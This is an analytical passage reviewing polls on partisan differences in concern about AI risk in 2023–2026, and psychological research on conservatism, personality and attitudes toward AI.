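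A party split attributed to YouGov that year shows 31% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats very worried, which is hard to reconcile with the April result of 19% overall. If Republicans were 30% of the sample and Democrats 35%, they would account for nearly 17 of the 19 points, leaving only about 7% of everyone else very worried. Independents rarely differ so much from both parties. The split may come from another sample or question, so it is safer not to rely on it.

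YouGov's figures by ideology are more useful because they cover both ends of the period. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share of liberals had risen 19 points to 61%, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed, at 44%.

The difference between the two sides therefore went from −3 to 17, a swing of 20 points. Pew's party gap also swung by 20 points between 2023 and 2026. The exact match is partly luck, since each figure has a margin of error and YouGov compared ideologies instead of parties. But the two pollsters used different samples and questions and still found movement in the same direction and of roughly the same size, so the reversal is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one survey.

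Pew and YouGov found different trends on the right, however. Republicans became less concerned after 2023 on Pew's question about daily life, but conservatives' answers to YouGov's question about extinction did not change. Republicans may have grown more comfortable with chatbots and other everyday uses without changing their view of the risk of extinction. It's also possible that some of the Republicans who became less concerned don't call themselves conservative.

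Liberals' fear of extinction probably didn't rise steadily, because the public's didn't. YouGov found that 46% of adults were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023 and 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for late November and early December 2024, from a survey of 1,110 adults that used the same phrase about the end of the human race. In June 2025, YouGov again found 43%. Much of the increase on the left may therefore have come after the end of 2024.

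In YouGov's early polling, people more familiar with AI were more likely to worry that it would end humanity. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents.

By the autumn of 2026, a large majority expressed some concern when the question was mildly worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Roser breaks this down into 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The 27-point gap between this figure and YouGov's 46% from 2023 does not measure a rise in concern, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether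 future AI systems "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. People can worry about the first and still think the second is too remote to worry about.

### The Economist/YouGov poll of September 2026

In YouGov's poll for The Economist of 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). This was one of the widest party gaps so far.

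The 24-point gap is far too large to be explained by chance. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,401 registered voters, and if about a third belonged to each party, the margin of error on the gap would be 6 to 8 points, depending on the weighting. Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, so Republicans were the unusual group on this question.

Still, 24 points is probably the top of the range, partly because it reflects a difference in intensity, counting only people who chose "very serious", the strongest answer available. Some of the other 71% of Republicans presumably thought the risks were serious but not very serious. The parties can look much more alike when milder answers are included. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's October 2025 survey, about 85% of each party called AI at least somewhat risky.

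YouGov also reported independents separately instead of counting leaners with the parties, which tends to make the parties look further apart.

The order of the questions may have mattered too. In the list of tables for the September poll, a question on confidence in Trump's handling of AI comes eighth, after several on approval of Trump, and the questions on AI's risks don't appear among the first 40 or so. If the tables follow the order of the questionnaire, respondents were asked to judge Trump's handling of AI before they rated its dangers. That could push Democrats towards "very serious" and Republicans away from it. Measuring the effect would take an experiment that varied the order.

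Finally, the sample comes from an opt-in panel, which people volunteer to join. Roser excluded all such polls from his comparison because they can be badly biased. His example is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% with a randomly recruited panel. Careful weighting makes YouGov's results more reliable than that poll's, and a bias that stayed the same from year to year would largely cancel out when comparing YouGov's own surveys. Bias is a bigger problem when comparing YouGov's results with Pew's.

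Earlier Economist/YouGov polls in 2026 asked about AI in different ways, so they don't make a proper series with the September question. They do give some idea of the party difference earlier in the year:

- In February, 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all and 35% trusted it a fair amount or a great deal. YouGov (2026) found Republicans more likely to trust it than Democrats or independents.
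- In March, 47% expected entirely or mostly negative effects on society and 16% expected positive ones, according to YouGov (2026).
- In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

In AP-NORC's September poll on the same subject, the Democratic figure was almost the same as in the May poll, but the Republican figure was 14 points lower. This is weak evidence that Republicans became more comfortable with the pace of AI over the summer, because the two pollsters recruit people differently and treat independents who lean toward a party differently. In Pew's series, Republican concern hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026.

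The heading of YouGov's September article mentions both big benefits and rising concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a poll from the same month, describes a similar mix of optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs. A Democrat who expects AI to cure diseases may also call its risks very serious, so the 53% doesn't measure how many Democrats think AI has nothing to offer.

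### When the parties crossed

Pew's figures show that Democrats overtook Republicans in concern about AI sometime between the summer of 2023 and the summer of 2026. Republicans were 13 points ahead in August 2023 and 1 point behind in June 2025. If the gap closed at a steady rate, the parties were level in the spring of 2025. But the rate may not have been steady, and the true gap in June 2025 could have been about 3 points either way, so it is more accurate to say that the parties were level during 2025 than to name a month.

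Two other studies from that autumn had similar results. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, found in an October 2025 study that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. In the Wisconsin survey, conducted the same month, the parties were within a point of each other on risk.

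Democrats then became the more worried party in early 2026. The Annenberg survey that began in February found them 7 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to affect the country badly, though that gap was close to the margin of error. Annenberg's summer survey found a 5-point gap, which could be chance, but Pew, with a larger sample, found a 7-point gap on its own question in June. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI and jobs, according to da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. By September, YouGov found liberals 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry about AI causing human extinction.

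Opinions of AI companies also split by party over roughly the same period. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats thought about equally well of AI companies in 2024 (Washington Times, 2026). By 2026, Democrats had hardly any favourable opinion of them, and Republicans had become more positive. The poll measures reputation, and somebody can despise a company without fearing its product. But it suggests that the parties had not yet separated in 2024, which fits Pew's dates.

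Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, by February 2026, Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. This is probably not further evidence of a change in views on AI risk, because respondents to such a question are partly rating whoever is in office. In a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump returned to the presidency, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. Democrats evidently still believed that a government could regulate AI, so their answers about Washington can't be used to date any change in how dangerous they thought the technology was.

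It is fairly clear that Republicans were more worried in 2023, the parties differed little in 2025, and Democrats were more worried in 2026. Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025, but Pew's surveys are too far apart to show whether the change began before or after that.

The direction of the reversal is clear, because both series with comparable figures from before and after show it. Its size is much less certain, and credible polls can support describing the parties as either nearly united or far apart. In surveys from June to September 2026, the gap was 5 points on AI's overall effect on the country, 7 on concern about daily life, 14 on jobs, 17 on extinction (between liberals and conservatives) and 24 on whether the risks are very serious.

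### Less worried, but not optimistic

Republicans could have become AI optimists, or they could simply have become less worried than Democrats. Most of the evidence supports the second description.

In Pew's June 2026 survey, only around one in ten Republicans were more excited than concerned about AI, about the same as among Democrats. Another 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and most of the remaining 40% or so were presumably equally concerned and excited. Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. Many of the people who became less concerned must have moved to the middle answer, because the excited group was still so small afterwards.

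Strong enthusiasm is rarer still. Roser cites an October 2026 Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". If Republicans and their leaners are 40% of adults, at most about 5% of them could have answered "extremely good", and only if nobody else did.

The main evidence on the other side is the Fox News poll from April 2026, in which 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI and most Democrats had an unfavourable one. But Fox asked for an overall opinion, which someone might base on a chatbot that helps with their emails, and unlike Pew it offered no middle answer. Together, the two polls suggest that many Republicans like AI somewhat but are also uneasy about it.

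Republicans are now less concerned about AI than Democrats, but they are still at least as concerned as either party was in 2021, before ChatGPT. In 2026, 49% of Republicans were concerned, which was well below their 2023 peak but slightly above the 2021 estimate for Republicans and 18 points above the 2021 figure for Democrats.

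## Whether conservatives are more fearful of AI by temperament

When Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, psychologists explained the difference by temperament rather than current politics. They argued that conservatives are more sensitive to threat than liberals, and that AI is new, uncertain and possibly dangerous. If temperament were the main cause, Republicans should still be more worried today, and right-wing people in other countries should be more worried than left-wing people there.

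### The uncertainty-threat model

Psychologists call this account the uncertainty-threat model of political conservatism. John Jost and colleagues, who developed it in the 2000s, describe conservatism as resistance to change combined with opposition to equality. In their view, both meet a need to reduce threat and uncertainty. Familiar institutions are predictable, and people in a settled hierarchy know their position in it. Someone who feels this need strongly will therefore tend to find conservative politics reassuring.

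Some supporting evidence comes from laboratory studies in which conservatives, compared with liberals, showed stronger skin responses to unpleasant stimuli, saw more threat in faces with ambiguous expressions, and more readily believed warnings about possible hazards.

To get from this to AI, researchers use a standard definition of perceived risk:

perceived risk = how serious the consequences would be × how likely they seem

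Few people know how likely an AI system is to fail, so threat-sensitive people have plenty of uncertainty to react to. The consequences of failure depend on the task. A driverless car can kill its passengers, while a bad film recommendation wastes an evening. The model therefore implies that conservatives will be warier than liberals of AI used for high-stakes tasks, and that the two groups will differ little over trivial uses.

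The evidence for the model is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A critical evaluation and research agenda for the study of psychological dispositions*, reviewed research on the wider idea that conservatives and liberals differ psychologically. Most of the studies surveyed adults about their personality and politics at the same time and correlated the answers. By adulthood, people have had years to absorb the outlook of their political side, so a correlation can't show whether temperament shaped their politics or the other way round. Some personality questionnaires also include partly political questions, which guarantees some correlation.

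Arceneaux and colleagues cite an analysis of 313 samples, with more than 180,000 observations, that found a small correlation of about 0.13 between psychological rigidity and conservatism. This means the two share less than 2% of their variation. Results varied so much that a single study was as likely to find a weak negative correlation as a strong positive one. The link was also stronger for social than for economic conservatism, and stronger among students than in the general population.

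Arceneaux and colleagues call the evidence that conservatives are more sensitive to threat weak and narrow. They don't reject the idea, but think it may hold only in some contexts. They accept that inherited differences account for roughly a third of the variation in political attitudes, so some deep-seated disposition probably matters. But this doesn't show that the disposition is sensitivity to threat.

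### Five experiments on AI aversion

The fullest attempt to apply the model to AI is Castelo and Ward's *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published a year before ChatGPT's release. It reports five online survey experiments on AI aversion, meaning low comfort with relying on AI for a task or low trust in AI to do it.

For the first, they recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants read a short introduction to AI, then rated from 0 to 100 how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. They gave both ratings for diagnosing diseases, for driverless cars and for AI in general. Finally, they rated their own conservatism on the same scale.

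The first two rows of the table give standardised coefficients for social conservatism, adjusted for age, gender, income and education. A coefficient of −0.19 means that people one standard deviation more socially conservative were, on average, 0.19 standard deviations less comfortable.

| | Diagnosis | Driverless cars | AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism and comfort | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
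| Conservatism and perceived risk | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Variance in comfort explained by conservatism alone | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Variance explained after adding age, gender, income and education | 5% | 9% | 7% |

The more conservative people were, the less comfortable they were with AI in all three cases. But conservatism alone explained only 1% to 4% of the variance in comfort, so it was a weak predictor. Gender was the only other characteristic consistently linked to comfort, with women about 10 points less comfortable than men on the 100-point scale.

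A relationship this weak between individuals can still produce a visible gap between parties. Suppose that Republicans and Democrats are on average 1.5 standard deviations apart in conservatism, which is plausible for parties that divide so heavily by ideology. With a coefficient of 0.15, they would be about 0.23 standard deviations apart in comfort with AI. Near the middle of a bell curve, a small shift moves about 40% of people past a given point for each standard deviation. The party gap would therefore be:

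0.4 × 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.09, or about 9 points

That is almost as large as the 13-point gap Pew found in 2023, so the small share of variance explained is not a good reason to dismiss the temperament theory.

#### Perceived risk as the link

Castelo and Ward also tested whether perceived risk explains the relationship, using a method called mediation analysis. One thing mediates the effect of another when it carries that effect along, as a wet road does between rain and skidding. Here the proposed chain is that conservatism leads people to see more risk in AI, which makes them less comfortable with it. The analysis splits the total relationship into two parts:

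total = direct + (a × b)

Here *a* is the relationship between conservatism and perceived risk, and *b* is the relationship between perceived risk and comfort among equally conservative people. Their product is the part of the relationship between conservatism and comfort that perceived risk accounts for. For driverless cars, *a* was 0.21 and *b* was −0.76, so perceived risk accounted for −0.16 of the total relationship of −0.20. The remaining direct relationship of −0.04 could easily be chance. For diagnosis, perceived risk accounted for about two-thirds of the relationship.

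Perceived risk couldn't explain why conservatives were less comfortable with AI in general, because they weren't significantly more likely to call it risky. Castelo and Ward suspect that the phrase "AI in general" made people think of a mixture of applications, such as surgery and smart thermostats. Pollsters mostly ask about AI in general, so the evidence that perceived threat drives conservatives' discomfort is weakest for the kind of question on which the parties switched positions.

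Mediation analysis also can't show the direction of causation. A person who dislikes the idea of a driverless car may call it risky because risk sounds like a better reason than dislike. "How risky is this?" and "How comfortable would you be?" are nearly the same question, so the answers would be strongly correlated under almost any theory. Castelo and Ward acknowledge that their data are correlational and also fit other models.

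The introduction to the first experiment may also have influenced the answers. Participants read that AI could put many people out of work, and that it might develop its own goals and start to manipulate or hurt humans. If conservatives more readily believe warnings about hazards, this passage could have created some of the measured difference. The later experiments left it out.

#### Serious and trivial tasks

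In the second experiment, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with each of 27 tasks. A separate group had already rated how consequential the tasks were, ranking diagnosing disease highest and evaluating jokes lowest. More conservative people trusted AI slightly less with the consequential tasks (a coefficient of −0.04), but conservatism was almost unrelated to trust in AI for the other tasks (−0.01).

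This is the pattern the model implies, but −0.04 is tiny. Castelo and Ward split the tasks at the midpoint of the scale, so they counted 21 of the 27 as consequential, including scheduling events and recommending gifts. The contrast might be sharper for tasks that are clearly dangerous. But the more than 11,000 ratings came from 417 people, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the result is probably less certain than its statistical significance suggests.

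In the third experiment, Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to consider either AI that drives a car or AI that recommends music. On average, people rated the car's risk at 64 out of 100 and the music's at 21. More conservative people saw more risk in the car (0.27) but not in the music (0.04). Nobody had read about AI's dangers this time, so the warning can't fully explain the result of the first experiment.

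#### Attempts to change conservatives' minds

Castelo and Ward then tried to reduce conservatives' aversion through moral reframing, which means arguing for something in terms of the audience's moral values. Earlier researchers had used it to raise conservative support for universal health insurance. Conservatives tend to place more weight than liberals on purity, loyalty and authority, while liberals tend to place more on fairness and care. In the fourth experiment, 400 people read either that AI in healthcare would reduce the number of diseased and infected people or that it would give everyone fairer access to treatment.

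The purity argument made no significant difference to conservatives, whose average support was 6.8 with it and 6.5 with the fairness argument. It lowered liberals' support from 7.9 to 7.1. Only about 54 participants counted as conservatives, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on them. In a fifth experiment, Castelo and Ward tried again with 200 people who called themselves conservative, using a conservative text that also appealed to tradition and patriotism. Support was about the same with either text, at 6.2 with the conservative one and 6.3 with the liberal one.

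This failure is consistent with a deep-seated aversion, but a 150-word text from university researchers is a weak test of whether an attitude can change. Castelo and Ward suggest that the arguments might work better from sources conservatives trust. They also mention that all their results could instead reflect conservatives' dislike of the companies that make AI, such as Google and Facebook, which many on the right regarded as hostile to them. Conservatives could change their minds about a company in a year or two, much more easily than they could change their temperament.

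### AI in government and AI in a music app

A study in Israel seems at first to support the temperament theory. In *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024) surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023 about using AI in government decisions. They combined the left with the centre because few participants were left-wing. On a scale from 1 to 6, average support was 3.14 on the centre-left and 2.85 on the right.

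Both figures are below the midpoint of 3.5, so neither side was keen. Political side explained about 2% of the variance in support, similar to what Castelo and Ward found for conservatism and comfort. The right was more likely to worry that AI decisions would harm them or their families. But the two sides didn't differ significantly in how much fear and anxiety they reported feeling at the thought of AI in government, which doesn't fit well with a theory based on fear. The clearer emotional difference was that the centre-left felt more excitement.

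The timing makes the result hard to interpret. Israel had recently elected the most right-wing government in its history, and large protests had begun against its plan to weaken the courts. On a scale of warmth from 0 to 100, the centre-left gave the government 12 and the right gave it 49. Participants on the centre-left may have liked the idea of AI making decisions mainly because they disliked the people making them. In line with this, participants who felt less able to influence politics were more supportive of AI. Gur and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend repeating the study under other governments. They also cite conflicting American research. One study found the right more favourable to automated government decisions, while another found the left more favourable to AI in policing.

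However, in six studies with 1,548 participants, Paul, Mohanty and colleagues (2026, *Swipe right*) found that conservatives were more likely than liberals to accept AI's suggestions for films, music and recipes. They attribute this to resistance to change, one half of the uncertainty-threat model. People generally believe that AI recommends things similar to what they chose before, which appeals to those who prefer the familiar.

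*Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the researchers tested this explanation. In one study, participants chose between a music app that relied on their listening history and one that offered new and unexpected songs. Conservatives were significantly more likely to pick the app that relied on their history, while liberals split more evenly. When a recommendation departed from a person's past choices or came from an unfamiliar service, conservatives were no more likely than liberals to accept it.

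The researchers also advertised an AI-generated playlist on Facebook, and people in conservative areas clicked on it more often. This measures real behaviour, so it usefully supplements answers about imagined recommendations. But it is weaker evidence about ideology, because the researchers classified areas by how they voted, and the people who clicked in a conservative area weren't necessarily conservatives. Such areas also differ from liberal ones in age, income and much else.

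These findings show that "conservatives fear AI" is too simple a summary of the theory, but they don't contradict Castelo and Ward, who expected conservatives to be wary only when the stakes were high. The same resistance to change could make a person refuse a driverless car and welcome a playlist of old favourites. This makes the theory harder to test, because a supporter can use it to explain either result afterwards. Paul and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether the political difference would go away when they changed one feature of the recommendation, and it did.

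### Temperament and the reversal in the polls

Between 2023 and 2026, the gap between the parties in Pew's surveys swung by 20 points, leaving Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans. Adults' temperaments change too slowly to explain this, so something else must account for nearly all of the swing.

Temperament might still push conservatives towards worry while a stronger influence pushes the other way. If temperament adds the 9 points estimated above, other influences must have shifted the gap by about 16 points in the opposite direction to produce the 7-point Democratic lead in Pew's June 2026 survey. The reversal therefore rules out temperament as the main cause of the party gap, but temperament could still have a small effect.

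The theory might still explain why Republicans became less concerned. Driverless cars and chatbots were strange in 2021 and are now familiar, and a person who dislikes uncertainty should relax as a technology becomes ordinary. But familiarity doesn't explain why Democrats became more concerned by the same amount, since AI became familiar to them too.

YouGov's figures on human extinction are even harder to reconcile with the theory. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If conservatives were more sensitive to threats, they should have been the first to react as warnings about extinction spread, because it is about as serious as a threat can be.

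### Evidence from other countries

Toronto residents who placed themselves further to the right were slightly more supportive of AI (a standardised coefficient of 0.04) and more inclined to say that its use should be encouraged (0.08), according to *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence* by Mansell, Beyer and colleagues. The paper analysed a survey of about 5,400 residents in June and July 2023, within weeks of the Pew survey in which Republicans were the more concerned party. Its estimates allow for age, education, employment, income, gender and familiarity with AI. If conservatives are warier of AI because of how they respond to threat, the pattern in the Pew survey should also appear outside the United States.

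The same survey included a short measure of openness to experience, the personality trait that covers curiosity and liking for new things. Right-wing participants scored lower on it, as the psychological literature suggests. So they had roughly the temperament that the theory attributes to conservatives, but not the aversion to AI that it predicts.

Support for AI was below average among voters for both the left-wing New Democrats and the right-wing populist People's Party, and above average among voters for the centre-left Liberals. Conservative voters' support was close to average, but of the five main parties' voters they were the keenest on encouraging AI's use. Mansell and colleagues think that populist voters on both sides may worry more about losing jobs to automation, though they didn't test this. The survey is limited because its participants were volunteers in one large city, most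 of them placed themselves on the left, and only 76 had voted for the People's Party.

#### Seven countries and a choice of rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a much larger survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, conducted in December 2025 with at least 2,000 people in each country. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, and it was above the midpoint in every country.

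Lundgren and Tallberg used a linear regression to see which characteristics went with stronger support for regulation, controlling for country, age, gender, education, income, occupation, knowledge of AI, and trust in government and technology companies. People who saw AI mainly as a risk to society scored 0.63 points higher on support than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Compared with people in the centre, people on the left scored 0.09 points higher and people on the right 0.04 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

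Perceived risk clearly predicts support for regulation better than ideology does, but this is weaker evidence against the temperament theory than it seems. In Castelo and Ward's account, conservatism affects attitudes to AI through perceived risk. A regression that holds perceived risk constant would therefore show almost no effect of ideology even if the theory were right. Right-wing people may also want less regulation in general, which could hide any extra fear of AI.

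An experiment in the same survey avoids much of this problem. Participants saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature changes a proposal's chance of being chosen. Aiming for safety rather than innovation raised that chance by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of either other feature.

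Lundgren and Tallberg then compared groups of participants without controlling for other factors. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity, but the left and the right had similar preferences. If right-wing people found AI more threatening, they should have chosen safety more often, whatever they thought of governments writing the rules.

This is good evidence against a general link between right-wing politics and fear of AI, with two reservations. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three economic questions, on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. The threat model is better supported for social conservatism, which those questions don't cover. Lundgren and Tallberg also pooled the seven countries, so if the right is more worried in one country and less worried in another, the two effects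 could cancel out. Even so, a pattern that reverses between countries would suggest that national politics matters more than a shared conservative temperament.

#### Values in 24 countries

A survey with a much wider range of questions helps to fill the gap on social conservatism. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses provisional data from the World Values Survey, based on interviews with 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, including the United States, in 2024 and 2025. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which is close to a direct question about AI optimism. Of the people who chose one or the other, 57% said good.

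Flanders and Nungsari first trained a machine-learning model to predict each person's answer from 287 other questions in the survey. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model distinguished them correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful question by far was whether science and technology make the world better. Some socially liberal views, such as openness to immigration and support for access to contraception, also went with a favourable view of AI. This is mildly in line with the threat model, but each of these views contributed much less to the prediction than the science question.

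They then sorted people into 11 groups with similar values and social positions, without using their answers about AI. If social conservatism made people fear AI, the traditional and religious groups should have been the most pessimistic. The lowest figure did come from one of them, the "religious social traditionalists", among whom 49% of those with a view said AI was good for humanity. A group hostile to immigrants and other outsiders was next, at 51%. But three other religious or traditional groups were at 60% or 61%, well above the 54% in the most socially liberal group, which was secular and cosmopolitan.

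The highest figure, 62%, was in another secular group. Together, the 11 groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in people's answers, so almost all the disagreement about AI was between people with broadly similar values. The boundaries of the groups depend partly on technical choices, but Flanders and Nungsari found that the link between group and answers was about as weak when they redrew the groups with equal numbers of people from each country.

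Comparisons between countries don't support the idea that traditional societies fear AI, either. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, which formed the most religious and traditional cluster, had the highest average share of people saying AI was good, at 66%. The average was 61% in the most secular and liberal cluster, which included the United States, Canada and Sweden. The 66% figure is probably slightly too high, because people who hadn't heard of AI were excluded, and there were more of them in the traditional countries.

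Liberal views on sex, marriage and family life were associated with a more favourable view of AI in the middle cluster, ten countries including Kenya, Pakistan and Peru. There was no clear relationship in the secular cluster. This contrast became less certain when Flanders and Nungsari used only the countries surveyed in 2024, but it is the opposite of what you would expect from the American research. Psychologists have found the strongest support for the threat model in rich Western societies like those in the secular cluster.

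## Personality and general outlook as predictors of AI optimism

People with similar values still disagree about AI, as Flanders and Nungsari's survey of 24 countries shows, so some of the disagreement might come from differences in character. Most researchers who look for such differences use the Big Five, the standard model of personality, which has five traits:

- Openness is curiosity, imagination and a liking for new things.
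- Conscientiousness is self-discipline, care and reliability.
- Extraversion is sociability and energy in company.
- Agreeableness is warmth, cooperativeness and a readiness to trust people.
- Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and to react badly to stress.

Personality and general outlook are mostly weakly linked to attitudes toward AI. Open people might be expected to find AI exciting and neurotic people to fear it, and the evidence supports some guesses of this kind. However, one trait goes with liking AI in some studies and disliking it in others.

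### How attitude scales work

Pollsters often rely on a single question about AI, while psychologists usually combine the answers to several. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) wrote 24 statements and cut them to 12 for the ATTARI-12 questionnaire. Four statements are about what people think of AI, four about what they feel, and four about what they would do. Half are favourable to AI and half unfavourable. The German version, reproduced in *Hybrid Panels* (2026), includes the statements that AI will make the world better and that it has more disadvantages than advantages.

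People rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 5. Researchers then reverse the answers to the unfavourable statements, so that a 5 becomes a 1, and average all the answers. Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements matters because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The scores are fairly stable over time. When 150 German students answered twice, about a month apart, their two scores had a correlation of 0.80.

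The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), which Schepman and Rodway published in 2020, gives each person two scores. Its positive subscale has 12 statements, including one that AI can bring the country new economic opportunities. Its negative subscale has eight, including "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". According to *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway advise against adding the two scores together. They also reverse the scoring of the negative statements, so a high score on the negative subscale normally means a favourable view of AI. Some researchers don't reverse it, which makes results easy to misread.

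The two questionnaires reflect a disagreement about whether liking AI and fearing it are opposite ends of one dimension or two separate things. Stein and colleagues think they are opposite ends. In their analysis, a single general attitude accounted for 79% of what the 12 answers had in common, and the other 21% came from negative wording. A questionnaire that puts all its negative statements in one subscale could therefore seem to measure two things partly because of its wording.

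But wording probably doesn't explain everything. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans to rate the risk and benefit of possible developments in AI on the same kind of scale. People who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. The correlation was strong (−0.64), but the two ratings still shared only about 41% of their variation. Large majorities of Americans in the Wisconsin survey also called AI both risky and beneficial.

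A single score is good enough for finding out who likes AI overall, but it puts people who have both high hopes and strong fears in the middle, with people who have no strong feelings.

### Agreeableness and suspicion

After testing their questionnaire, Stein and colleagues used it to study personality. They registered 11 predictions in advance and recruited 353 Americans through Mechanical Turk, which Castelo and Ward had also used. After they removed people who had answered carelessly or too quickly, 298 remained. Three predictions held. The table gives standardised coefficients from the final analysis, which included all 11 characteristics together. A positive number means a more favourable view of AI.

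| Characteristic | Prediction | Coefficient | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | more favourable | 0.27 | yes |
| Conspiracy mentality | less favourable | −0.22 | yes |
| Older age | less favourable | −0.17 | yes |
| Openness | more favourable | 0.11 | narrowly missed |
| Conscientiousness | less favourable | −0.01 | no |
| Extraversion | more favourable | 0.07 | no |
| Neuroticism | less favourable | 0.10 | no |
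| Machiavellianism (manipulativeness) | less favourable | 0.09 | no |
| Psychopathy (callous impulsiveness) | more favourable | −0.05 | no |
| Narcissism | more favourable | −0.05 | no |
| Being male | more favourable | 0.04 | no |

Together, the 11 characteristics explained 14% of the variance in attitudes, or about 11% after a standard correction for using so many. Agreeableness had the largest coefficient, but a person one standard deviation more agreeable than average would score only about 0.2 points higher on the five-point scale.

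Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to suspect that powerful people are hiding things. Many people who don't believe in conspiracy theories would agree with one of the five statements in the questionnaire for it, that the public never hears about many important events.

Stein and colleagues think that trust explains both personality results. Most people can't judge an AI system for themselves, so their opinion depends on whether they trust the people who build and run it. Agreeable people tend to trust others, and people with a conspiracy mentality don't. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure trust in AI companies. Suspicion could also make people favour AI. In September 2026, Trump said there was a conspiracy *against* AI, and a suspicious person who believed him would see the technology favourably. The study is too old to show whether his claim has weakened the link between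 conspiracy mentality and negative views of AI among his supporters.

The researchers recorded participants' political orientation but left it out of this analysis, so the study can't show whether agreeable and disagreeable people with the same politics differ in their views of AI. About two-thirds of the participants were men, and most had a university degree.

### A positive outlook on life

Some people might be optimistic about AI simply because they are optimistic about most things. In *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, Talik (2026) tested this with a December 2023 survey of Polish adults. Positive orientation is a general tendency to view oneself, one's life and the future favourably. Participants also rated four statements about AI's effects and value on a scale of 1 to 10, for a total between 4 and 40. The average total was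 22.5, close to the neutral midpoint of 22.

People with a more positive orientation did think better of AI, but the correlation was only 0.15. If both characteristics follow a bell curve, the share of people with an above-average outlook who also have an above-average view of AI is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With a correlation of 0.15, about 55% of people who are more cheerful than the median would also be more optimistic about AI than the median, compared with 50% if the two traits were unrelated. Knowing that someone is cheerful therefore hardly helps predict what they think of AI. Even this small correlation may partly reflect a tendency among some people to give generous ratings to everything, which would raise their scores on both questionnaires.

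Among the Big Five personality traits, only neuroticism correlated significantly with attitudes to AI (−0.11). Talik then used mediation analysis to test whether positive orientation explains such links. Each additional point of neuroticism was associated with a score 0.35 points lower on the AI scale, and the less positive outlook of more neurotic people accounted for 0.17 of those points. Talik calls the mediation total because the remaining relationship was not statistically significant. But the remainder was also about 0.17 points, so outlook accounted for only about half of the relationship.

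Agreeableness had almost no overall relationship with attitudes to AI, apparently because two small tendencies cancelled out:

−0.12 (total) = 0.19 (through positive orientation) − 0.31 (direct)

Agreeable people tended to have a more positive outlook, which was associated with liking AI. Among people with equally positive outlooks, however, the more agreeable ones liked AI slightly less. Talik suggests that kind and cooperative people may have more moral worries about new technology, but proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The result was only just statistically significant, and Talik hadn't preregistered the analysis.

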